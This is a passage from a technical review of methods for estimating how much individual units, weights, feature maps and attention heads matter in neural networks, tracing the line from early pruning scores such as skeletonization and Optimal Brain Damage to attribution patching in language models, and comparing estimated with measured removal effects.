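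y = tanh(x − 2) + tanh(−x − 2)

The output is −1.93 at x = 0 and rises to −0.24 at both x = 3 and x = −3. The products of the weights along the two routes are 1 and −1, so their sum, the connection weight, is zero, while Garson's method counts both routes.

Examples like this may help to explain why a later simulation reached the opposite result. Fischer (2015) argued that most earlier comparisons shared the same methodological shortcomings, and designed a study of nonlinear regression to avoid them. Garson's method did better than connection weights in every sample he simulated. The two studies need not contradict each other, since each tested particular kinds of data, but together they show that neither formula is better for all data.

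The "known" importance of an input in a simulation also depends on how the experimenter defines importance. Suppose the target equals x₁ and the simulation includes an x₂ that correlates with x₁ at 0.9. Then x₂ also correlates with the target at 0.9, but its coefficient in the equation is zero. A method that ranks x₂ highly is wrong if importance is defined by the coefficient, but not if it is defined by correlation with the target.

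Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, replaced one input at a time with random values on held-back data and measured how much worse the network predicted. Their score is therefore a removal effect with a random baseline. It recovered the correct order on all their simulated data sets and did at least as well as connection weights. The method works for any architecture because it needs only the network's predictions, not its weights. However, random replacement can produce impossible combinations of correlated inputs. For neural networks with correlated inputs, the manual for the statistics program JMP recommends a separate sampling option that accounts for the dependence.

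### In applied fields

These measures remained in use after the debates about pruning ended. *Interpreting neural network decisions*, a chapter on finance, uses Garson's method and derivatives to interpret networks for fraud detection and mutual funds. R Documentation's *Importance {rminer}* describes software for the R language that can measure an input's importance by gradient, variance or range.

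Franceschini and colleagues (2019) list four families of methods in ecology: partial derivatives, weights, perturbing one input at a time by set amounts, and Lek's profile method, which varies one input while holding the others at fixed values. A profile keeps the whole curve instead of reducing it to a number, so a saturated input shows up as a curve with a flat end. The curve still depends on the values chosen for the other inputs. For example, in the network with the switch, the profile of x₁ is completely flat if x₂ is held at zero.

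## How well the estimates matched measured removal effects

With simulated data, researchers could compare importance scores with relationships they had defined themselves. For a trained network, they can compare a score with the measured removal effect. Papers on pruning often run together three standards for judging a score:

- Size: a part with a score of 0.2 really does raise the error by about 0.2 when somebody removes it.
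- Order: the score ranks the parts as their measured removal effects do.
- Recovery: the network does about as well as before once somebody has deleted the lowest-scoring parts and retrained the rest.

A score can rank parts correctly even when its estimates of their removal effects are far off. Skeletonization's estimate for cue A was about twelve times too small, but A still ranked first. When parts are similarly important, accurate estimates can still rank them in the wrong order. For example, if two removals raise the error by 1.00 and 1.05, and the estimates are 1.05 and 1.00, both estimates are within 5% but the order is wrong.

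How well a network recovers after removal and retraining depends on the network as much as on the score. Retraining repairs damage, so a network with enough spare units can recover even from a bad choice of what to remove. If two weights are duplicates, for example, retraining makes up for the loss of either one, whatever their scores. Recovery also doesn't test the scores of the parts that were kept. The exclusive-or example behind Hassibi and Stork's claim that magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage "often remove the wrong weights" showed a failure to recover, not an error in the predicted size of an effect.

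Ramachandran and Pratt, in *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation*, chose which hidden units to delete without estimating any removal effects. They treated each unit as a yes-or-no question about the input. Their procedure keeps the unit that best separates the training patterns by class, then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until every group contains a single class. It deletes the units it never picked. On a heart disease task, this removed an average of 9.6 of 20 hidden units. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on the training set and 3.0 on the test set, and about 30 more passes through the data restored it. The network could therefore spare nearly half of its hidden units, but Ramachandran and Pratt didn't compare this with deleting the same number at random, so the result doesn't show that the information measure picked the best ones to delete.

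The settings of a pruning method, such as how many parts to delete at once, also affect recovery. *Neural Network Pruning and Pruning Parameters* compared two promising methods and found that their many adjustable settings could easily cancel out their advantages. Thimm and Fiesler (1997), in *Pruning of Neural Networks*, point out general pitfalls of pruning but identify the best methods only for high-order perceptrons, which are networks that use products of inputs.

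### Zeroing every weight in a sine network

Segee and Carter measured removal effects directly by setting each weight in trained networks to zero in turn and measuring the error. The networks had one input, one output, one to three hidden layers and between 150 and 250 weights, and were trained to compute the sine function between −π and π. Segee and Carter also tested copies that had the same starting weights but had units removed by skeletonization during training.

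In the pair of networks they plot, the unpruned one had 180 weights and the pruned one had 62. One might expect the larger network to cope better with losing a weight, but it didn't. Zeroing any one of several weights raised its root-mean-square error by at least 0.707, which is the error of a network that always outputs zero. (The paper's conclusions begin by calling such networks fault tolerant, but the sentence has evidently lost a "not", because the next one says that losing a single weight often ruins the function.)

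Pruning mainly removed small weights. No weight below about 0.3 in magnitude survived, and the remaining weights corresponded almost one to one with weights in the unpruned network. The extra 118 weights were therefore not backups for the important ones. This is good evidence that skeletonization's estimate, ρ̂, correctly identified the least important units in these networks.

The relevance estimate was less informative about single weights. The most damaging deletions generally involved weights attached to units with a large absolute value of ρ̂, but those units also had weights that could be deleted with little effect. A unit's ρ̂ predicted the effect of deleting its largest weight reasonably well. The use of absolute values suggests that the sign was unreliable, since a negative ρ̂ predicts that removing the unit will help. One possible reason, shown in the earlier example with targets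 of 1.5 and 2.5, is that effects on different patterns can cancel in the linear-error estimate when a network has to match quantities.

Segee and Carter concluded that ρ̂ correlated well with true relevance, but that the magnitudes of a unit's weights would predict it just as well without a second backward pass. A unit with low relevance could in principle have large weights, but this didn't seem to happen in practice. Reed and Marks reported that the variance of the weights into a unit predicted its relevance well. However, the sine function was a favourable test for magnitude, because a network with a single input can't have the redundant, correlated inputs that made weights misleading in the cue salience task.

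### Why magnitude often works

Gorodkin and colleagues derived a simple rule that helps explain the success of magnitude. They considered a network with one layer of tanh hidden units and one linear output. Let wⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and Wⱼ the weight from that hidden unit to the output. The Optimal Brain Damage saliency of wⱼᵢ is then:

sⱼᵢ = ½ wⱼᵢ² Wⱼ² × average of [f′(netⱼ)² xᵢ²] over the training patterns

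Anyone can read the two weights off the network, but the average requires data. Gorodkin and colleagues assume that the trained weights follow a normal distribution around zero, that the input values are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are many training patterns. The net inputs of all hidden units then have the same spread, so the average is nearly the same for every weight. This leaves:

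sⱼᵢ ∝ wⱼᵢ² Wⱼ²

A weight of 0.6 into a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 1 is therefore more important than a weight of 1 into a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 0.5. The saliency of an outgoing weight is proportional to Wⱼ², so ranking outgoing weights by magnitude is correct. Gorodkin and colleagues obtain the same rules for a network with a tanh output unit and a different error function.

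Under these assumptions, plain magnitude always agrees with the rule for incoming weights when it ranks two weights into the same hidden unit, because they share the same Wⱼ. For weights into different hidden units, it agrees three times out of four. In half of these pairs, the incoming weights differ by a larger ratio than the outgoing weights, so they determine the order. In the other half, the outgoing weights determine it, and the incoming weights give the same order half of the time by chance. Magnitude may do better in real networks, because the gradient for an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, so the two probably tend to grow together.

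Gorodkin and colleagues tested their theory on strings of ten values, each −1 or 1. The network had to tell whether a string contained two or three clumps of 1s. It had 40 hidden units and 481 parameters, and they trained it on 79 of the 792 possible strings. They computed the saliencies of the 400 input weights by the usual second-derivative formula, and the distribution of their logarithms matched the predicted curve well. The weights were also roughly normally distributed, although they started from a uniform distribution.

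This match supports the assumption about the weights, but it is weak evidence that w²W² ranks them correctly, because shuffling the saliencies among the weights would leave the distribution of saliencies unchanged. The task also suited the theory, since inputs of −1 and 1 always have a square of 1 and no input could matter more because of its scale. The network had about six parameters per training pattern, and its final weights varied more when its starting weights had varied more, which suggests that much of the initial randomness remained after training. Pruning would remove many of these spare weights, and the assumptions might not hold for the rest.

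Gorodkin and colleagues didn't delete any weights in this experiment, so it compares two estimates without testing either against a measured removal effect. They also set the targets to −0.9 and 0.9 instead of −1 and 1, to avoid saturation that would make the second-order approximation less accurate.

### Measured deletions and Karnin's path

In their textbook, Reed and Marks trained a network with three hidden units to reproduce ten patterns, each with a single input on. They deleted weights one at a time and plotted the measured change in error against the Optimal Brain Damage saliency. Small saliencies predicted the changes reasonably well, and larger networks with 60 hidden units in two layers showed a similar pattern.

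The estimates matched the measured effects less well in the partly pruned network, even after it was retrained and the saliencies were recomputed. Removing some weights with small saliencies then did much more damage than removing weights with larger ones. The estimate was therefore least reliable when few spare weights remained, which is also when a wrong choice is most harmful. This is consistent with the digit network results, where estimates and measurements agreed up to 30% deletion, though that experiment compared total effects and this one compared single weights.

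Karnin's 1990 estimate, described earlier, scales up a sum of slopes from the training run. If w₀ is the weight's starting value and w_f its final value, the formula is:

Ŝ = [w_f / (w_f − w₀)] × Σ (−∂E/∂w × Δw), summed over the training steps

In plain gradient descent, Δw is minus the learning rate times the slope, so the sum equals the total of the squared weight changes divided by the learning rate.

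For example, suppose E = ½(1 − w)² and training moves w in small steps from 0.1 to 1. The sum is 0.405, and scaling it gives 0.45, while deleting the weight would raise the error by 0.5. The estimate is slightly too low because the slope is steepest between 0 and 0.1, a range that training didn't cover. The scaling can also produce large errors. For a weight that starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.31, the fraction is 0.31/0.01 = 31, so small chance variations in training can determine its score.

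In the earlier example of two duplicate weights, if both grow from 0 to 0.5, Karnin's estimate gives each of them 0.25, twice the measured effect of deleting one alone. But the two estimates add up to 0.5, the exact effect of deleting both, so here the estimate divides the combined effect correctly between the weights. Neither of the second-order saliencies did this.

### Removing feature maps from image networks

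In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared estimates with measured removal effects in convolutional networks, removing whole feature maps instead of single weights. They took VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 4,224 feature maps, and trained it further to recognize 200 species of birds. They then removed each map in turn and measured the absolute change in the loss. They ranked the maps by this change and compared the ranking with those from several scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They made the same comparison for AlexNet, an earlier image-recognition network, and for other sets of images.

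| Network and images | First-order, within layers | First-order, across layers | First-order, across layers, rescaled | Optimal Brain Damage, across layers | Weight magnitude, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
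| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The first-order score ranked maps fairly well within a layer but poorly across layers, because its scale differed from layer to layer. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer fixed this, but the rescaled score no longer predicts how much the loss changes. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of images, Optimal Brain Damage ranked maps best across layers, and plain magnitude also beat the first-order score.

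Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, got closer agreement by reusing Mozer and Smolensky's gate. They placed a gate after each feature map, squared the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate, and averaged the squares over batches of images. They compared this score with the change in loss they measured after setting the map to zero. The table gives the correlations across all layers on ImageNet. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight line.

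| Network | Gate score, Pearson | Gate score, Spearman | Weight magnitude, Pearson | Weight magnitude, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.376 | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.537 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.967 | 0.932 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The estimates ranked the maps well, at least for single maps. Although the first derivative averages to zero at a minimum, its square can still be informative because squares can't cancel. Molchanov and colleagues also relate the average square to the Fisher information, which equals the expected curvature of the loss if the network's predicted probabilities are correct. Their first-order score may therefore work partly because it measures curvature, as Optimal Brain Damage does.

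They also say that the high Pearson correlations for ResNet and DenseNet mean they can predict the change in loss almost exactly. This doesn't follow, because Pearson's correlation ignores constant factors. If every estimate were a twelfth of the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Their definition of importance also squares the change in loss, which hides whether removing a map raises or lowers the loss. In VGG11-BN, the estimates ranked the maps almost perfectly, even though the estimated and measured values were some way from a straight line.

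Comparing predicted and measured changes directly is a better test of whether the estimates are the right size. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) compares them for a small language model, where the median measured change was within about 10% of the prediction.

In ResNet-18, moving the gates from after batch normalization to before it reduced the Spearman correlation across all layers from 0.924 to 0.295. Batch normalization, which many image networks use, adjusts each map's activations to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The correlation probably fell because normalization undoes small changes in scale. Turning a gate down by 10% then has almost no effect on later layers, but turning it off removes the map's signal completely. The slope at the open gate is therefore close to zero even for an important map.

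Optimal Brain Damage's estimates had a correlation of 0.901 with the measured effects in the same network, but the method pruned that network badly without retraining. The correlation was computed with squared saliencies, while the pruning used signed ones, as the original method prescribes. Some diagonal second derivatives were negative, contrary to the method's assumption that the network is at a minimum of the loss, so the method deleted the corresponding maps first. Molchanov and colleagues found that these deletions made the network unstable.

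Ranking single filters well also doesn't guarantee a good choice of several to remove together. *OrthoReg* (2020) argues that adding up the importance of single filters treats them as independent, although filters in the same layer are often highly correlated. In a small network, Molchanov and colleagues tried every combination of filters in the first layer. For small numbers of deletions, the best combination did little better than repeatedly deleting the filter whose removal did the least harm at that point. This result supports deleting a few filters one at a time with fresh measurements after each deletion, but not deleting many filters using a single ranking.

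Measurements can also supplement the estimates. *Composition of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning with a Myopic Oracle* (2020) describes a method for choosing which channel, and therefore which feature map, to remove. It takes the channel ranked lowest by each of several scores in turn, until it has a short list of, say, three. It then sets each candidate's weights to zero and measures the change in loss. This requires only that at least one score rank a harmless channel near the bottom, so the sizes of the scores don't matter.

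*FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the first-order estimate may be inaccurate in deeper layers, where removing units with small scores can still raise the loss noticeably. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) explains why an ablation score and a score based on the gate derivative can agree. Both approximate the same ideal measure of how strongly a task depends on a part of the network. If their errors are at most δ₁ and δ₂, the two scores can differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂. This bound is useful only when both errors are small, so agreement in one network doesn't establish agreement in another.

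### What retraining hides

In *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019) used each of 396 scores to prune five image networks one channel at a time. They compared the scores by the pruning results rather than by correlation with measured removal effects. For the best score of each type, the table shows the largest share of convolutional weights they could remove before test accuracy fell by more than 1%.

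| Network | Any score, no retraining | Weights only, with retraining | Gradients, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 20.0% | 76.7% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 22.3% | 34.6% | 39.5% |
| NIN | 27.1% | 37.6% | 51.7% |
| AlexNet | 65.4% | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 69.3% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

Scores that used gradients did best in every network, but scores based on weights alone came fairly close. The comparison probably favors gradient-based scores a little, because there were more of them to choose the best from. Retraining made a bigger difference than the type of score in all five networks. But among scores that led to similar final results, those that worked well without retraining needed fewer retraining steps. Persand and colleagues also found that keeping the first-order term often improved second-order scores, since the gradients were rarely zero.

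Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether even exact removal effects predict accuracy after retraining. They removed sets of filters, measured the training loss, retrained each network and measured its test accuracy. They compared the loss and accuracy using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of network pairs in the same order on both measures minus the share in opposite orders. If a smaller loss before retraining leads to higher accuracy afterward, the correlation should be clearly negative.

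In a tiny digit network with ten filters or units per layer, they could test every possible set. When they removed two of the ten from a single layer, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. When they removed eight, the correlations were −0.44, −0.09 and +0.24. For larger networks they had to sample sets at random, and the correlations were 0.02 for ResNet56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet18. The ResNet18 figure, as printed, is in the wrong direction. In a vision transformer, they compared ten random sets of attention heads. In 26 of the 45 pairs, the set with the lower loss before retraining had the lower accuracy afterward.

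If a perfectly measured removal effect can fail to predict which network will recover best, then neither good nor poor recovery shows whether an estimate of that effect was accurate. However, the experiments on larger networks compare random sets, and a good score would probably choose a set whose removal does far less damage than any of these. Retraining may erase small differences among badly damaged networks, but the advantage of a careful choice might last.

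Feng and colleagues found that after only a small part of the full retraining, measured performance predicted the final result much better. They also accept that removal effects remain a valid guide when the network is not retrained, as with SparseGPT.

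## Gradient estimates of ablation and patching in language models

Researchers who want to explain a language model don't retrain it after removing a part, so retraining can't make up for a bad estimate. Direct testing also takes far more computation than it did for Mozer and Smolensky. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count about 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing each of them by activation patching would mean running the model 2.7 billion times for one pair of prompts.

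### Every patch from three passes

A language model keeps a separate running sum for each token of its prompt. At every token's position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares each position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

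Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the estimate with the two-names task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is Mary. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is John. The measure, m, is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". To test an activation a, activation patching gives it its value from the other prompt and reruns the rest of the model. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in m instead:

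estimated change in m = (a_patched − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

The slope here comes from the clean run because the patch would alter that run. Nanda instead patches from the clean run into the corrupted one, and so takes the slope on the corrupted run.

The estimate takes one forward pass on each prompt to get all the activations and one backward pass to get all the slopes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so there are 120,000 possible patches of one head at one position in a 100-token prompt. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes and calculates that the estimate is about 30,000 times faster than making all these patches.

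The estimated score of a whole layer of heads is also the sum of the individual heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because the gradient for an early head already includes its effects through later heads.

Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole running sum. Normalization is one reason. Suppose the running sum is (1, 0), a patch changes it to (0, 1), and m is the first entry after the model divides the sum by its length. The patch lowers m from 1 to 0, but the estimated change is 0 because the slope of m at (1, 0) is zero in every direction. For a smaller patch, to (1, 0.1), the estimate would still be 0, but it would be nearly right because m would fall by only 0.005. According to Kramár and colleagues, Nanda recommends treating the divisor as a constant,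 which gives the correct change of −1 for the large patch. The gates that Molchanov and colleagues placed before batch normalization gave poor estimates for a similar reason.

### A gate with another baseline

Setting a_patched to 0 and m to the error E turns attribution patching into skeletonization. Mozer and Smolensky's gate α multiplies a unit's output o, so the derivative with respect to the gate is o times the derivative with respect to the output:

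ρ̂ = −∂E/∂α = −o · ∂E/∂o = (0 − o) · ∂E/∂o

In the earlier table, a hidden unit brought a linear output to 0.9 when the target was 1, and skeletonization gave it a score of 0.18. Attribution patching gives the same score, because it multiplies the slope of the squared error at 0.9 (−0.2) by the change the patch makes to the activity (−0.9).

For any other baseline b, the gate α moves the activation from b to a instead of from 0 to a, so the activation is b + α(a − b). Minus the derivative of m with respect to α, at α = 1, is (b − a) · ∂m/∂a, which is the general form of attribution patching. Like ρ̂, attribution patching therefore has the basic weakness of replacing the area under a curve with the curve's height at one end.

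### Why the estimate survives training

In a fully trained network, ρ̂ is zero for every unit. Attribution patching mostly avoids this problem because m is usually a quantity other than the training loss, such as the logit difference between two names, and training doesn't bring the slope of that quantity to zero. Even when m is the training loss, researchers compute it on a small set of chosen prompts, and the slopes only have to cancel out over the whole training set.

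The choice of baseline can also help. In a network with biases, moving a unit slightly towards a constant is equivalent to slightly changing its outgoing weights and the biases of the units it feeds, so the slope for a constant baseline is still zero at a minimum of the training loss. But an activation from a matched prompt varies between prompts, and in general no single change to the weights has the same effect as patching it in, so the slope need not be zero.

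The estimate is zero if m is the divergence between the patched model's predicted probabilities and the intact model's, for the same reason as in *CoCurve*. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out this problem and use task-specific measures instead. Taking the slope on the corrupted run should also avoid the problem, because the divergence from the clean run is not at its minimum there.

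*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, recommends measuring patching effects by the logit difference. It argues that most of these effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues instead measured the log probability of the correct token. They note that the logit difference is linear in the final logits and so might make attribution patching look more accurate than it is. An estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the measure as well as the model.

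### Gates on attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied a gate like Mozer and Smolensky's to attention heads. They studied an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early language model, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first measured the effects of removal directly by setting the output of one head at a time to zero. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it.

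Most layers could also work with only one of their heads. The clearest exception was in the English-to-French translation model, in the last layer of heads that attend to the English sentence as the French one is generated. Keeping only the best of that layer's 16 heads lowered the model's score of 36 by 13.6 points.

To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed a single ranking. They scored each head h by the derivative of the loss L with respect to its gate ξₕ:

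Iₕ = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξₕ|, evaluated with the gates open

This is skeletonization's estimate, except for the absolute value. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative contributions from different examples would otherwise cancel. They also rescaled the scores within each layer, as Molchanov and colleagues had recommended for image networks. Without retraining, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably.

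Removing heads in order of this score gave better results than removing them in order of their measured individual effects, which is surprising if the score only approximates those effects. The way the effects were measured may explain this. They were recorded as changes in translation quality or accuracy, and accuracy is coarse because it changes only when an answer flips. The effects were also signed, so heads whose removal seemed to help were removed first. Molchanov and colleagues found that even exact effects gave a worse pruning order when the sign was kept.

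*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a similar result. Pruning heads by its own gradient-based score worked much better than pruning by measured differences in accuracy, and about as well as pruning by the first-order score. These comparisons are evidence that such scores are useful for pruning, but they don't show that the scores accurately predict the effects of individual removals.

The gating method of Michel and colleagues falls between skeletonization and attribution patching. Like skeletonization, it uses a baseline of zero and measures the training loss, but it scores attention heads and uses the absolute value of the slope on each example. Attribution patching replaces the zero baseline with an activation from another prompt, and the training loss with a measure chosen for the task.

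### Descent or rediscovery

Matching formulas don't establish that one method came from another. The papers' references document part of the history:

- **Molchanov and colleagues** cite Optimal Brain Damage and describe their own score as resting on the same core idea, although they keep the first-order term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped. They also cite Reed's 1993 survey of pruning methods. They add that Figurnov and colleagues had arrived at a similar score independently.
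- **Michel and colleagues** cite both Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, and call their score equivalent to that of Molchanov and colleagues.
- **Kramár and colleagues**, one of whom is Nanda, credit Figurnov, Molchanov and Michel with earlier versions of the formula.

None of these three papers cites skeletonization, the 1988 paper with the closest formula. The documented line of citations runs from Optimal Brain Damage through the pruning of image networks to the gates on attention heads.

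The evidence that attribution patching descends from this line of work is weaker. Nanda derives it by treating a patch as a small change to the model and replacing the model with a linear approximation, and describes the piece as the write-up of an unfinished project at Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues later acknowledged a resemblance to the earlier work. Independent rediscovery of Mozer and Smolensky's formula is the most likely explanation, but a missing citation is weak evidence for it, since ideas can also spread through surveys and textbooks. Pruning researchers still knew of the 1988 paper, which Tanaka and colleagues mentioned in 2020.

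### Saturation and cancellation again

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to shortlist parts of a model, then actually patch those parts. This second step reveals parts that the estimate ranked too high, but it can't recover important parts that were left off the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for causes of estimates that were much too small. They found two, saturation and cancellation, which were also among Mozer and Smolensky's objections to judging a unit by its weights.

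Saturation mostly affects queries and keys, because they feed directly into the softmax. When a head can attend to only two positions, the weight on the first is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Suppose this difference is 6, which gives the first position a weight of 0.998, and a patch to the query changes it to −2. The weight drops to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02, about 45 times too small.

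Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the step exactly. For each patched query or key, they recompute the attention weights and multiply the change by the slope of m with respect to the weights. They still treat the rest of the model as linear. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

When a part affects the output by several routes, the effects can cancel. Suppose its direct effect on m is 5 and its effect through later layers is −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If we overestimate the size of the effect through later layers by 4%, we get −4.992, and the estimated total is 0.008, a twenty-fifth of the true effect. Self-repair can cause this cancellation, because later parts then offset the direct effect of a patch.

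To avoid missing such parts, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the slopes that pass through that layer's output. They average the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the number of layers. In the example, suppose the model has ten layers and one of them carries the whole effect of −4.8. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the part's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.008. The final score of 0.56 is nearly three times the true effect, but it is large enough to put the part on the short list.

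Only two of the three neurons that gained most from this step fit the explanation. Their direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects, which indicates heavy cancellation between the direct route and the others. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of the step, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

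Kramár and colleagues call the version with both corrections AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the parts with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer than patching parts in random order, in blocks or in random subsets, and the corrections generally reduced the number further. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts.

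These results concern the order of the estimated effects, and Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones. Their target and their score also differ slightly. The target is the absolute value of the average effect, while the score averages absolute values. If patching a part raises m by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the target is 0 and the score is 1.

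They also offer a way to check for parts that the short list missed, which is to patch random subsets of the remaining parts and calculate from the results an upper limit on the effect of any single part. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, an assumption that interactions between weights violated in Optimal Brain Damage.

### Connections between parts

An important head may pass its information to only one or two of the later parts. Because every part reads the running sum, researchers can change what one later part receives from one earlier part and leave everything else alone. They call such a connection an edge. Syed and colleagues extended the estimate to edges:

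estimated effect of an edge = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂m/∂e

Here e is what the earlier part contributes to the later part's input. Edge attribution patching scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand. On average, it recovered these circuits better than ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time based on actual patching.

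The method succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. In a small model that completes the documentation of computer functions, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects of patching edges. The estimates and measurements had almost the same spread but often differed for individual edges. Syed and colleagues concluded that the estimates were too large by a factor of about two, because the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. That doesn't follow, because a weak correlation by itself flattens a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and dividing the slope by this gives a ratio of spreads of 1.02.

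They did find overestimates among the edges with extreme scores. When they gradually moved the activation for one of these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, the curve of m flattened, so the slope at the clean end predicted too large a change. Running ACDC on the edges they had selected with the estimate gave better circuits than the estimate alone.

### Averaging the slope along the path

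Moving an activation gradually also shows how to repair the estimate. If t runs from 0 at the clean activation a to 1 at the patched activation b, the exact effect of the patch is:

m(b) − m(a) = (b − a) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a dt, with the slope taken at a + t(b − a)

This is the area formula from skeletonization, with t = 1 − α. Attribution patching uses the slope only at t = 0, while integrated gradients averages the slope at several points along the path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs.

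Averaging the slope at a few points can be enough. For the hidden unit that skeletonization scored at 0.18, minus the slope with respect to the gate is 0.18 with the gate open and 1.8 with it closed. The average of the two is 0.99, which is the exact effect of removal because the slope of a squared error changes linearly. For the saturated attention head, the average slope at the midpoints of five equal steps between 6 and −2 is 0.111. Multiplying this by the total change of −8 gives −0.887, within about 1% of the true effect of −0.878.

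This works for one patch at a time. To save computation, researchers often move many activations together, and the average then no longer gives the effect of a single patch. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a paper on pruning attention heads, describes the method of *Self-Attention Attribution*, which scales all the attention weights in a layer together from zero to their actual values. The scores therefore divide the effect of the whole layer's attention among its heads. With a single step, the formula uses only the derivative at the actual weights, so each score is an attention weight times its derivative. This is the same form as ρ̂ apart from the sign.

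The path-averaged form of edge attribution patching moves all the edges at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, credits it to Hanna and colleagues. According to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), each forward pass applies every patch partially, and the method averages the resulting slopes. Ten steps need ten backward passes in total, instead of ten for every edge.

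For example, suppose m is the product of two activations, both equal to 1, and the patches set them to 0. Patching either one lowers m by 1, and so does patching both. Plain attribution patching gives each activation a score of −1, which is exact for single patches, but the scores sum to twice the joint effect. Along the shared path, the average slope of m with respect to each activation is 0.5, so each gets a score of −0.5. These scores sum to the exact joint effect, but each is only half the effect of a single patch.

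Dividing a joint effect may suit the search for circuits better, because a circuit is usually tested by patching everything outside it at once. The circuit is faithful to the extent that the model can still do the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares the methods on subject-verb agreement. With about 250 edges, the circuit from plain edge attribution patching shared more parts and edges with the circuit from real patching than the path-averaged circuit did. But it was much less faithful than the other two, probably because it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

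Overlap with a known circuit is a poor test. On the two-names task, the smallest circuit from plain edge attribution patching that contained 90% of the hand-found parts had a faithfulness of 0%. On a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%. These results weaken the evidence from Syed and colleagues, whose main comparison relied on overlap with hand-found circuits.

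### How close the estimates come

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the model sizes that Kramár and colleagues had not. They patched parts of models with up to 9 billion parameters and compared the effects with several estimates. For each prompt, they took the five parts with the largest true effects, averaged each estimate's absolute errors on those parts, and divided by the range of the true effects. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The estimates in the last two columns include a term for curvature, which one adds once for the whole patch and the other adds separately in each of five smaller steps.

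| Model and task | Attribution patching | Slope averaged over 10 steps | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3 | 17.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8 | – | 8.4 | 3.5 |
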